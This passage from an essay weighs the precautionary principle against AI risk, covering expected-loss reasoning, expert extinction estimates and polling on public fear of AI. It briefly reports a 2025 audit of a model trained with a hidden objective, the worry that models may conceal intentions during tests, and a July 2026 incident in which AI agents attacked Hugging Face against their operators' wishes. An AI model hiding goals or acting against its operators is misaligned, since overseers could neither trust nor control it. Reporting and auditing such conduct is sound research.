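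The paralysis argument defeats a rule that forbids every risk, but not a rule that compares risks. Sunstein mentioned in 2002 that a better principle would pay careful attention to unlikely catastrophes, and he developed the idea in two later books. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he defended an "anti-catastrophe principle" for potentially catastrophic dangers whose probability nobody can estimate. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), he defended limited use of the maximin rule, which is to choose the action with the least bad worst outcome. He thought this could be reasonable if the worst outcome was grave, nobody could assign probabilities, and avoiding it didn't mean giving up enormous benefits. With AI, the last condition would be the hardest to meet, since many people expect enormous benefits.

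### When nobody knows the odds

Andy Stirling, a professor of science policy at the University of Sussex, replies in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (2016) that critics misunderstand what precaution is for. He regards it as a way of investigating dangers rather than a rule for deciding what to do about them.

His argument depends on the distinction between risk, uncertainty and ignorance in the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*. Under risk, people know all the possible outcomes and can give each a reasonable probability, as an insurer can with house fires. Under uncertainty, they know the outcomes but have no adequate basis for the probabilities. Under ignorance, they don't know all the outcomes. Before 1974, for example, nobody suspected that the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans might destroy the ozone layer.

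Stirling argues that risk assessment, by its own definition, applies only to the first of these conditions. Experts who produce a single probability under the others have to make assumptions, and equally respectable studies of energy or chemicals can reach very different answers by making different ones. Established companies are often best placed to get their own assumptions accepted. Stirling writes that precaution "is about steering innovation, not blocking it". A precautionary regulator would gather more information, compare the alternatives and examine the claimed benefits as critically as the alleged dangers.

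When companies began making the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, nobody could have predicted the harm, but people knew that the chemicals lasted a long time and would spread around the world. A regulator could have concluded that any harm would be slow to undo, without knowing what it would be. The same reasoning would justify more scrutiny of open AI models, which nobody can recall once they are released, than of models that stay on their developer's computers.

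Sunstein and Stirling disagree less than they seem to. In *A Precautionary-Principled Approach Towards Uncertain Risks*, the Dutch psychologist Charles Vlek divides the precautionary principle into three rules, about evidence, decisions and keeping dangers under control. Sunstein attacks the rule about decisions, while Stirling mainly defends the rule about evidence. Stirling also concedes the premise of Sunstein's argument when he says that precaution applies to every option, including doing nothing.

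But investigation takes time, and in the meantime a product is either on sale or not. The European Environment Agency itself warns against "paralysis by analysis" and wants governments to act once they have reasonable grounds for concern. Governments still need some way to decide, however well they investigate.

### A safeguard that costs 10

Suppose a safeguard costs 10 units and halves the chance of losing 10,000. If the chance of the loss without the safeguard is *p*, the safeguard reduces the expected loss by 5,000*p*. This is more than the safeguard costs when *p* is above 0.2 per cent.

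| Chance of the loss | Expected loss avoided | Is a cost of 10 worth paying? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 2.5 | No |
| 0.2% | 10 | Breaks even |
| 1% | 50 | Yes |
| 10% | 500 | Yes |

Someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 10 per cent should both buy the safeguard. If it cost 200 units, it would be worth buying only above 4 per cent, so only the second person should buy it. A government therefore doesn't need accurate odds to justify a cheap measure, such as making companies report accidents, but it does need them for an expensive one, such as halting AI development.

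Even a good safeguard will usually look like a waste of money to a buyer who judges it by what happened afterwards. If the chance of a loss is 1 per cent and the safeguard would prevent it half of the time, the safeguard makes a difference in only 1 case in 200.

The maximin rule, which considers only the worst outcome, advises against the safeguard. The worst outcome is a loss of 10,000 without the safeguard and 10,010 with it, because the safeguard costs 10 and only halves the chance of disaster. The case for most real precautions is that they make a disaster less likely, so it requires at least a rough idea of probability. Furedi is right that the worst case alone is a poor guide, but that is consistent with buying the safeguard.

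Expected-loss calculations also stop working when somebody treats the loss as infinite, as people sometimes do with human extinction. A safeguard that halves the probability of extinction still leaves an infinite expected loss, so the calculation cannot justify spending any amount on it, though it may seem to. A government could instead try to minimise the probability of extinction at any price, but it would then have to spend everything it had to reduce a one-in-a-trillion danger slightly, and every other imaginable route to extinction would have an equal claim on the same money. The seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven made it worth living as a believer, and critics made the similar objection that rival religions can promise the same reward for incompatible ways of life.

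Very large finite losses cause a milder version of the problem. If the loss were 10 billion units, the safeguard would be worthwhile whenever the probability of that loss exceeded two in a billion. Nobody can tell whether a new danger's probability is above or below that threshold. A sensible decision-maker would keep the loss finite and ask for some evidence before acting on very small probabilities.

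Safeguards can also cause catastrophes. If this one had a chance *q* of causing a separate loss of 10,000, it would be worth buying only when *p* was more than 0.2 per cent plus twice *q*. With *p* at 1 per cent, a side risk of 0.4 per cent would cancel the benefit. If both losses were unlimited, the expected loss would be infinite with or without the safeguard, so the calculation could not favour either choice. This is the paralysis Sunstein describes.

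Most of the argument over drastic measures is about the odds, as a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky shows. He wrote in *Time* in 2023 that data centres in countries that break limits on computing power should face destruction by air strike, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. An air strike on a country with nuclear weapons could start a nuclear war. Suppose the policy would halve the danger from AI at the price in the example, and that a nuclear war would be as bad as the AI catastrophe. Someone who put the danger from AI at 10 per cent should then reject the policy if its chance of causing a nuclear war was more than 4.9 per cent. Yudkowsky puts the danger above 95 per cent, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), so he could accept a chance of nuclear war of more than 40 per cent.

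### Imagining the worst

Lee Clarke defends possibilistic thinking as a supplement to probability, not a replacement for it. In *Worst Cases* (2006), he argued that officials who call a disaster unlikely often fail to ask what would happen if it occurred. His earlier book *Mission Improbable* (1999) described oil companies' plans for cleaning up a huge spill in Alaska. The plans reassured people but had little chance of working when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989.

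The Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 is a good example of what he had in mind. Engineers had planned for a tsunami of about six metres, and the one that came was more than twice as high. It flooded emergency generators in the basements, and without power the reactors overheated. Even without agreeing on how likely such a wave was, the engineers could have asked what would happen if one came over the wall, and seen the point of putting some generators on higher ground. This would have cost little compared with a meltdown, so it would have made sense even if such a wave was very unlikely.

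AI companies could use the question in the same way. A company could ask what its agents would do if the barriers around a test failed, and have somebody watch for unusual traffic even if it thought the barriers were reliable. Clarke's method helps to find weak points, but one can always imagine another failure, so people still need estimates of cost and probability to choose which weak points to fix.

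### Witches and stopping rules

In *Witches, Floods, and Wonder Drugs* (1980), the American environmental scientist William Clark worried about searches for danger that never end. He compared the risk assessment of his time to the European witch hunts, in which no possible observation could clear a suspect. If she denied being a witch, the inquisitors said that was just what a witch would say and tortured her until she confessed.

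William Clark thought scientists who tested chemicals had fallen into the same habit as witch hunters. If they found nothing at a few parts per billion, they could look again at parts per trillion. If rats survived the largest dose that would fit in their food, the scientists could force-feed them or try rabbits. Without a rule for when to stop, a researcher could finish only by finding harm or running out of money. Clark's figure of half a million people burned as witches is about ten times what historians now believe, but his point doesn't depend on the number.

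Some fears about AI are hard to disprove with safety tests. If a model misbehaves, people take that as evidence of danger, and if it behaves well, they suspect it may be hiding its intentions. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes a related complaint in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She says that scientific claims must be open to disproof to differ from religious ones.

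Researchers can partly escape the trap by checking whether their tests work. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it, and three succeeded. If auditors can reliably find planted objectives, a clean audit of another model is some evidence that it has none. Inquisitors could not check their methods this way, because they had no known witches to test them on. Still, a planted objective may be easier to find than one that developed by accident in a more capable system.

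After a wave of witch burnings in Navarre, an inquisitor named Alonso de Salazar y Frías reviewed the evidence. By William Clark's account, Salazar never ruled on whether witches existed. He banned torture and required independent evidence for any accusation, and the number of witch trials in Spain fell sharply. Safety researchers could make a similar change by saying, before a test, which results would lower their estimate of the danger. People who think AI is safe should say which results would raise theirs. If their main evidence is that AI hasn't caused a catastrophe yet, only a catastrophe could prove them wrong.

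### How often are alarms false?

William Clark also complained that scholars had studied dangers that governments recognised too late, but not restrictions on things that turned out to be harmless. Hansen and Tickner looked for such restrictions in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 review for the European Environment Agency. They collected 88 alleged cases of needless regulation and judged four to be real: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and measures against saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. The swine flu response had a side risk too, since the vaccinations led to some deaths.

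Hansen and Tickner upheld a case only if a government had taken regulatory action and there was at least "high confidence", which they put at 67 to 95 per cent, that the danger was unreal. About a third of the cases failed because the risks were real. Wildavsky, for instance, had claimed that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, but an official assessment in 1996 found that it was damaging sensitive spruce and fir forests at high altitude. In another third, including the health effects of mobile phones, the evidence was still uncertain or disputed. Most of the others were alarms that had led to no regulation or cases in which reducing one risk had increased another.

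Most of the 88 cases came from a few books by critics of regulation, including Wildavsky's, so the proportion upheld doesn't show how often precaution is mistaken in general. Measuring that would take a random sample of precautionary rules. It's also unclear which way this selection biases the result. Critics presumably chose the worst examples they knew, which makes four look like very few. But they may also have favoured famous controversies, where the science is often disputed, over obscure rules.

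The criteria affected the result more. If every undecided case turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to about 33, more than a third of the total. Some of these cases probably will turn out to be harmless. In 2024, a review commissioned by the World Health Organization concluded that mobile phones probably don't cause brain cancer. But it is hard to establish with high confidence that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. Wildavsky objected when regulators demanded proof of safety before allowing a product, but under these criteria critics of precaution needed something close to that proof to show that a restriction was a mistake.

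Their definition also leaves out much of what the critics care about. A rule against a real but tiny risk doesn't count as a false alarm, however much it costs. The scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine doesn't count either, because no government restricted the vaccine. But the scare is one of the best examples of a harmful false fear, because frightened British parents refused the vaccine and vaccination rates fell.

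The European Environment Agency is not neutral either. Its *More or less precaution?*, a chapter in the same report, attributes much of the opposition to precaution to vested interests. The review still undermines lists of scares that supposedly came to nothing, since many of the items on them turned out to be real dangers or open questions. It is less useful for judging worries about AI, because no study could soon give high confidence that advanced AI will never cause extinction. By its criteria, the worry would stay undecided for as long as people kept building more powerful systems.

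### Do the probabilities mean anything?

Some warnings about AI are possibilistic. In September 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). That phrase could have meant almost any probability. But Evan Hubinger gave a number, and so have well over a thousand researchers in surveys.

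AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, carried out its newest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from a Hungarian business site, gives the details. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023 and received 2,052 replies. The response rate was 10 per cent, down from 15 per cent in 2023. The group analysed 1,580 replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

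The survey has two kinds of question about catastrophe. In one, respondents assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, a prediction market on the results, reproduces the wording. In 2023 the median probability for the extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent.

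The other kind asks how likely advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", a phrase that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes. Between 2023 and the newest survey, the median answer to the general version rose from 5 to 10 per cent, and the mean rose from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. Perhaps the median rose more because people like to answer in round numbers, so a small change of opinion can shift the middle respondent from 5 to 10 per cent.

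AI Impacts asked different respondents different versions of this question, one of which covered only the next hundred years. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends this as a way to check whether the wording affects the answers, and notes that the median answer to each of the three versions was 5 or 10 per cent in 2023. In the newest survey, 51 per cent of the 1,489 respondents across the three versions gave at least a 10 per cent chance, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

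These figures don't represent everyone who works on AI. The 51 per cent is about 760 people, fewer than 4 per cent of those AI Impacts invited. People who didn't respond may have been less worried, or just busier. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less. A self-selected group can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that before a talk on the subject at Harvard University, the audience's average estimate of a similar risk was 50.5 per cent.

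Wording also affects experts' answers, at least on other questions. In the newest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. The two questions are not identical, but a 56-year gap suggests that many respondents have no settled view of the future. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic, and a single bad hurricane can cost that much.

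A deeper objection is that nobody has a reliable basis for any such number. Hinton endorsed a figure while saying "Nobody knows how to estimate it". *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists individual estimates from below 0.01 per cent (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) to 99.9 per cent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). These estimates don't all refer to the same thing. The list gives Christiano's as 46 per cent, but his 2023 figure covered every way in which humanity might irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. His estimate for an AI takeover was 22 per cent.

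The commentator Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, argues that outsiders can usually trust experts who agree, but that experts on AI risk can't agree on anything. In the newest AI Impacts survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1 per cent or less and a quarter put it at 25 per cent or more. But agreement alone wouldn't prove much. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the median estimate from 241 AI models was 10 per cent, and that nine in ten gave estimates between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The models learned from much of the same text, so their estimates are far from independent.

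Other forecasters give much lower figures. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 per cent. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, earlier than both groups had predicted. Superforecasters' skill at predicting events such as elections and wars may not carry over to AI.

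Stirling would classify all this as uncertainty, and no survey can turn it into the kind of risk an insurer deals with. But a government still has to decide. If it refuses the safeguard that costs 10 units because nobody knows the odds, it acts as though the chance of disaster were below 0.2 per cent. The median superforecaster and at least three-quarters of the researchers put the chance higher than that. If the safeguard cost 1,000 units, it would be worth buying only if the chance were above 20 per cent, and most of the researchers should reject it. So even with rough numbers, a government can distinguish measures that nearly everyone should accept from measures that make sense only to pessimists.

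The example also assumes that the safeguard halves the chance of disaster. If it reduced that chance by only a hundredth, it would be worthwhile only if the chance was above 10 per cent to begin with, which is the researchers' median estimate. Surveys have concentrated on how large the danger is, but a government also needs to know how much a particular rule would reduce it.

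## Does fear of AI follow culture or danger?

Most people who worry about AI have never put a number on the danger. If Furedi is right, they worry because they live in a culture that sees change as a threat, and their worry should show patterns that pollsters can look for. Furedi didn't state these predictions himself, but they follow fairly naturally from his argument:

- People in rich, safe countries should worry about AI more than people in poor, dangerous ones, since Furedi's puzzle is that safety and fear have grown together.
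- A person's worry should depend more on their view of society than on what they know about AI.
- People who worry about AI should also worry about unrelated dangers, because the anxiety comes first and then finds something to attach itself to.
- Worry shouldn't change much when the evidence about AI changes.

All four assume that Western societies became more preoccupied with danger at some point, a historical claim that needs its own evidence.

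### Two centuries of the word "risk"

Li, Hills and Hertwig (2020), in *A brief history of risk*, looked for this change in a Google collection of more than 8 million books. They found that the word "risk" had become about four times as common as in the 1950s, rising steeply from about 1970. French, German, Italian and Spanish books showed similar increases. Furedi's count of "at risk" in British newspapers was a raw total, which would grow if the database added newspapers, whereas Li and colleagues divided by the total number of words. They also found the increase in a smaller collection with a steady mix of fiction and non-fiction, so it doesn't just come from Google scanning more scientific journals.

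The words that appeared near "risk" also became less pleasant. For each year, Li and colleagues averaged the pleasantness scores that modern volunteers had given these words. In the early 1800s they scored higher than the words near "danger", "hazard" or "death", but by the end of the twentieth century they scored lower.

Over the same two centuries, authors used "fear" and "danger" less and less, which weakens the apparent support for Furedi. A society that increasingly saw threats everywhere would probably have used those words more. The rise of "risk" may instead reflect a change in what the word means. In the smaller collection, the words closest to it in 1820 were "loss", "expense", "danger", "trouble" and "run". In 2000 they were "disease", "diabetes", "cancer", "rate" and "factors". Much of the increase may come from doctors and statisticians who needed a word for the chance of falling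 ill. Medical use could also explain some of the gloom, because "cancer" is an unpleasant word even in a calm sentence. Sociologists contributed too, since one cluster of words around "risk" includes "Ulrich", "Beck" and "modernity".

The dangers that authors wrote about also changed roughly when the real dangers did. War was the main one in the late nineteenth century and during the world wars, and discussion of nuclear risk peaked around 1985. Discussion of AIDS began within two years of the first American diagnosis in 1981, peaked around 1995, when American deaths from it also peaked, and declined after 2000. Li and colleagues contrast this with Glassner's view that people fear the wrong things, although books may be more sober than the television news he studied.

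People came to write about danger differently, but the change looks more like a growing habit of measuring and preventing harm than growing fear. Furedi could accept part of this, because he thinks the constant search for harms to prevent is a large part of the problem. The books stop in 2008, so they can't show how people reacted to modern AI.

### Rich countries and poor ones

In 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, reported on how people in 25 countries felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) gives medians across the countries of 34 per cent more concerned than excited, 42 per cent equally concerned and excited, and 16 per cent more excited than concerned. About half of people in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited. The lowest shares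 who were more concerned were 16 per cent in South Korea and 19 per cent in India, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

Other surveys find a gap between rich and poor countries. In November 2024, the University of Melbourne and the accountancy firm KPMG began surveying more than 48,000 people in 47 countries (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). Three in five people in emerging economies trusted AI systems, compared with two in five in advanced economies (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025).

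Many people used AI despite distrusting it. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66 per cent used it regularly, while *Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows* (Cyprus Mail, 2025) reports that 58 per cent considered it untrustworthy.

The polling company Ipsos asks people whether products and services that use AI make them nervous. In 2025 it surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries, and 52 per cent said yes, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The average across 32 countries in the 2026 survey was 50 per cent. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62 per cent of people in Britain are nervous about these products and services and 29 per cent are excited about them.

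On average, richer countries do seem warier, as Furedi would expect, but some countries don't fit the pattern. South Koreans are richer than Brazilians, live longer and are far less likely to be murdered, yet Brazilians are about three times as likely to be mainly concerned about AI. Singapore is one of the richest and safest countries, and Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) counts Southeast Asian countries, including Singapore, among the most optimistic about AI. Part of the evidence for this is that more than 80 per cent of Singaporeans expect AI to change their lives profoundly within five years, though people can expect such change and still dread it.

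Furedi's supporters could reply that his thesis is about the West, not wealthy countries in general, so South Korea and Singapore are not counterexamples. But they would then have to give up the claim that safety makes people fearful, and explain what else about the West makes people there fearful.

How pollsters recruit respondents also affects the results. Ipsos interviews people online, and in poorer countries its respondents tend to be more urban and educated than the rest of the population. Poushter and colleagues found that people who have less education or use the internet less are more likely to be mainly concerned, so online surveys probably understate concern in poorer countries. This can't fully explain the low concern recorded there, because Pew interviews Indians face to face and still found little.

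### Gain, familiarity and trust

Nicole Gillespie, who led the Melbourne study, thinks people in emerging economies trust AI more because they have more to gain from it. In her survey, 82 per cent of people in emerging economies reported benefits from AI, against 65 per cent in advanced economies. A shopkeeper who cannot afford an accountant gains more from a chatbot that can do the books than one who already employs an accountant. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* also reports that excitement "seems tied to economic outlooks". *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey of reactions to statements about AI, supports this explanation, finding that perceived benefits affected people's feelings about AI more than perceived risks did.

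The United States is a difficult case for this explanation, because American companies have made more money from AI than any other country's, yet Americans are among the most worried about it. But shareholders in AI companies are often not the people who fear losing their jobs to AI, so a country can gain a lot from AI even if many of its citizens expect to be worse off.

Familiarity might also reduce worry. People in emerging economies were more likely to report AI training (50 per cent against 32) and to say they understood AI (64 per cent against 46). But cause and effect could easily run the other way, since people who already like AI have more reason to learn about it. Hearing about AI, as opposed to using it, may increase worry, because nobody can worry about something they have never heard of. In Pew's survey, a median of 14 per cent had heard nothing about AI, according to IT-Online.

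A third possible explanation is trust in government. Someone who expects officials to keep AI under control has less reason to fear it, and Italy, Greece and Brazil, where many people distrust the government, are among the most worried countries. South Korea fits less well, because South Koreans trust their government about as much as people in other rich countries do.

All three explanations could be partly right. Emerging economies differ from advanced ones in many ways at once, so a comparison of 25 or even 47 countries can't show how much each explanation contributes. All three are alternatives to Furedi's explanation, because each could produce a gap between rich and poor countries without a culture of fear.

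### Hierarchists, individualists and egalitarians

Furedi writes as though a whole society had one culture. Wildavsky had a different theory, which he set out with the British anthropologist Mary Douglas in *Risk and Culture* (1982). They argued that each society contains rival cultures, and that people in each one notice the dangers that discredit the others. Kahan, in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, explains that Douglas sorted cultures by how far rank decides what people may do, and how far people depend on a group instead of fending for themselves. Three of the resulting types matter most:

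- Hierarchists believe people have different ranks and duties. They tend to dismiss environmental warnings, which imply that the people in charge are incompetent, but they worry about disorder.
- Individualists value competition and free exchange. They dismiss the same warnings because taking them seriously would lead to limits on business.
- Egalitarians value solidarity and dislike distinctions of rank. They see industry as a source of inequality, so they readily believe it is doing harm.

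Some versions add fatalists, who think precautions are futile.

Douglas and Wildavsky died before ChatGPT, but their theory is easy to apply to AI. It predicts that egalitarians will fear AI that makes a few companies richer, and that individualists will fear regulation more than AI itself. Its prediction for hierarchists is less clear, because they respect established experts and some of those experts are now warning about AI. The theory is about which dangers people notice, so it can't show that a danger is imaginary. For example, someone who already dislikes oil companies may be the first to notice that their petrol contains lead.

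Karl Dake, a student of Wildavsky's, wrote a questionnaire to measure the three cultures. An individualist, for example, would agree that "in this country, the most able rise to the top". People's scores correlated with many of their worries, but Dake reported only the statistically significant correlations.

Sjöberg (1998), in *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception*, tested the questionnaire on 141 members of a church organisation in Fresno, California. He asked them how serious they considered 36 social problems, such as crime and inflation, and how large they considered 51 technological and environmental risks. He then calculated how much of the variation in their answers he could explain with different kinds of information about them:

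| Information used | Variation explained in social concerns | Variation explained in risk ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Dake's worldview scales | 9.3% | 3.4% |
| Political attitudes | 7.1% | 2.7% |
| Trust in officials | 23.1% | 2.6% |
| Trust, general dissatisfaction and ratings of other dangers | 35.7% | 47.9% |
| All of the previous row, plus worldview | 39.5% | 48.7% |

Guessing each person's answers from their worldview, instead of guessing the average every time, would reduce the typical error by about 5 per cent for the social concerns and 2 per cent for the risks. In a sample this small, three scales of random numbers would appear to explain about 2 per cent of the variation, so the true figure for the risks may be close to zero rather than the measured 3.4 per cent.

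The 9.3 per cent figure also overstates the support for the theory. Worldview was best at predicting concern about issues such as poverty and racial injustice. But Dake identified egalitarians partly by whether they agreed that racial injustice is a very serious problem, so the scale partly measured the same concern it was used to predict.

Sjöberg concluded that the theory "simply is wrong", but that is too strong a claim to base on one church organisation, where about 60 per cent of respondents called themselves liberal and worldviews may not have varied much. He mentions an earlier study by Stanley Rothman and Robert Lichter, who surveyed American elites ranging from military leaders to liberal journalists. Their politics differed far more than the church respondents' did, and ideology explained more than 40 per cent of the variation in their views of nuclear power. Still, studies in Europe,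 mostly with a British version of Dake's questions, had explained only about 5 per cent.

Kahan, a law professor at Yale, blames the weak results on Dake's questions, which measure each culture separately, so one person can score highly as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian. Kahan instead uses two scales, one from hierarchy to equality and the other from individualism to community, and people answer his questions more consistently. But Sjöberg had estimated that even perfectly consistent answers would raise the typical result only from 5 per cent to 7. Johnson, Swedlow and Mayorga (2020) compared Kahan's questions with improved versions of Dake's. They called the overall power to predict people's views of risk "modest" and found it somewhat greater among people who knew more about politics.

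Worldview may matter more in a few bitter disputes than in how people judge danger in general. The Cultural Cognition Project (2016), Kahan's research group, found that people who reasoned most carefully were the most divided over climate change, fracking and carrying concealed guns. Kahan thinks people use their intelligence to defend what their own side believes. In disputes like these, better education wouldn't bring people together.

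### Is AI a political dispute?

Fear of AI doesn't divide Americans by party the way fear of climate change does. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were mainly concerned. Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021, but the gap has closed. By contrast, in a 2022 Pew survey, 78 per cent of Democrats and 23 per cent of Republicans considered climate change a major threat to the country.

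Party is only a rough guide to worldview, though, and similar totals could come from different worries. Egalitarians might worry about biased software and individualists about government surveillance. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) looked at worries in more detail, using a Pew survey from August 2024. In it, 5,255 Americans rated their concern about six dangers, including bias, impersonation and job losses, and answered questions about trust and regulation.

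Rafe and colleagues used a statistical method to group people with similar answers. The largest group, 43 per cent of the population, was mostly "very concerned" about each danger. Another 29 per cent were mostly "extremely concerned" about all of them. About 18 per cent were moderately concerned, and 11 per cent had mixed views and were the least worried overall.

Rafe and colleagues tried to predict which group people belonged to from their age, sex, education, income, party, ideology and other characteristics, but had little success. Sex made one of the biggest differences, with men having about twice women's odds of being in the least worried group rather than the largest. Education made almost no difference. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to be extremely alarmed, but conservatives were slightly less likely than liberals, so the two effects partly cancel out. By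 these estimates, a very conservative Republican's odds of being extremely alarmed rather than in the largest group were about four-fifths of a very liberal Democrat's.

Rafe and colleagues present their results as support for Douglas and Wildavsky, but their survey didn't measure worldview. It shows that politics and education both predict worry about AI poorly. To test whether worldview matters more than knowledge, researchers would have to give the same people Kahan's worldview questions and a quiz about AI. The quiz is needed because a person can have a doctorate and know nothing about AI.

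### Are people who fear AI afraid of everything?

In the 2024 survey, people also rated how big a problem six road dangers were in their communities, including speeding, drink-driving and phone use at the wheel. The group most alarmed about AI considered all six more serious than the other groups did. The differences were small, at 0.16 to 0.26 points on a three-point scale between the most and least alarmed groups.

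This fits Furedi's theory better than cultural theory, though Rafe and colleagues see it as evidence for the latter. Douglas and Wildavsky argued that each culture exaggerates some dangers and plays down others. Kahan's example is a rancher who dismisses global warming but fears that sexual misconduct will bring disaster on the community. Furedi's theory better accounts for people who think everything is getting more dangerous. Sjöberg's results also fit it better, because the best predictor of how someone rated a particular risk was their average rating of the others.

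Some of this could come from how people fill in questionnaires. Two equally worried people may give different answers because one uses the strongest option more readily. A question comparing AI with human drivers gave a different result. The moderately concerned group was the most sceptical of AI drivers, and the extremely alarmed group answered much like the least worried group. If a general dread of technology explained their answers, the extremely alarmed should have had the lowest opinion of AI drivers.

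Using differences between individuals to test a theory about a society is also a problem. If two neighbours share a culture but differ in how much they worry, their culture can't explain the difference, though temperament or a bad experience might. About 100 people die on American roads every day, so someone who calls speeding a major problem may just be well informed.

### Worry since 2021

Following one society over time is a better test of Furedi's theory. The figures from Pew Research Center (2026) show how Americans have answered the question about concern and excitement in each year since 2021:

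| Year | Mainly concerned | Equally both | Mainly excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The Pew Research Center interviewed 3,488 adults for the latest survey, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

Nearly all of the increase in concern came in one jump of 14 points between Pew's December 2022 survey, carried out about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its next one the following summer. In between, millions of people tried a chatbot, and heads of AI companies signed the statement on extinction. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) describes a similar "sudden movement" in its international surveys and says attitudes haven't changed much since.

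A culture that formed over decades can't by itself explain a 14-point jump in under eight months, so something about AI, or the news about it, must have triggered the jump. Furedi could still argue that ChatGPT had harmed very few people by then, and that a more confident society would have welcomed it. But people can learn about a danger before it hurts anyone, and a machine that suddenly writes fluent essays is a reason to reconsider what machines will soon be able to do. The survey can't distinguish people who changed their minds after using ChatGPT from those who had only read frightening headlines.

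Over the next three years, AI systems became far more capable, but the share of people mainly concerned about AI stayed between 50 and 52 per cent. The rise between 2025 and 2026 is small enough to be sampling error. That stability is harder to explain if worry follows danger closely. But the concern has also lasted longer than a moral panic should.

Part of the explanation may be that the question asks which feeling is stronger, not how strong each one is. If someone's concern and excitement both doubled, her answer would stay the same. This could be common, since Ipsos reports that many people feel both. Across the 32 countries in Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), people under 35 are the most likely to be nervous about AI (52 per cent) and also the most likely to be excited about it (56 per cent).

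Some more specific worries did rise. Pew Research Center found that Americans had become more worried about losing jobs to AI, and its *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) reports that concern among young adults kept rising as their excitement fell. The employers who blamed AI for job cuts that year might have made the cuts anyway, but young people looking for a first job have good reason to pay attention. A general culture of fear wouldn't explain why young adults in particular became more worried.

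Pew's latest interviews ended on 28 June 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so they can't show how Americans reacted. The attack would be a better test than ChatGPT's release of whether worry responds to evidence, because AI systems did something their operators hadn't wanted. ChatGPT mainly showed that AI was becoming more capable. Pollsters could ask people what happened in July and see whether those who know are more worried than similar people who don't. If knowing made no difference, that would support Furedi.

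### Are experts calmer?

If people fear AI because they don't understand it, experts should be less afraid. In 2024 Pew put its question to both the public and 1,013 AI experts in the United States. Of the experts, 15 per cent were mainly concerned and 47 per cent mainly excited, compared with 51 and 11 per cent of the public. Fifty-six per cent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public.

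Knowledge may explain some of that gap, but experts also have more to gain. About three-quarters of them expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with a quarter of the public. People who dislike AI are also less likely to make a career of it. The experts disagreed among themselves much as the public does, with 63 per cent of the men but only 36 per cent of the women expecting AI to have a positive effect on the country. These women knew a great deal about AI, so ignorance is a poor explanation for their doubts.

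The size of the gap also depends on the question. Experts and the public nearly agreed about regulation, with 56 per cent of experts and 58 per cent of the public more worried that the government would do too little than that it would do too much. The estimates of catastrophe that researchers gave AI Impacts are not reassuring either. A researcher can reasonably expect AI to improve her working life and still think it might lead to catastrophe.

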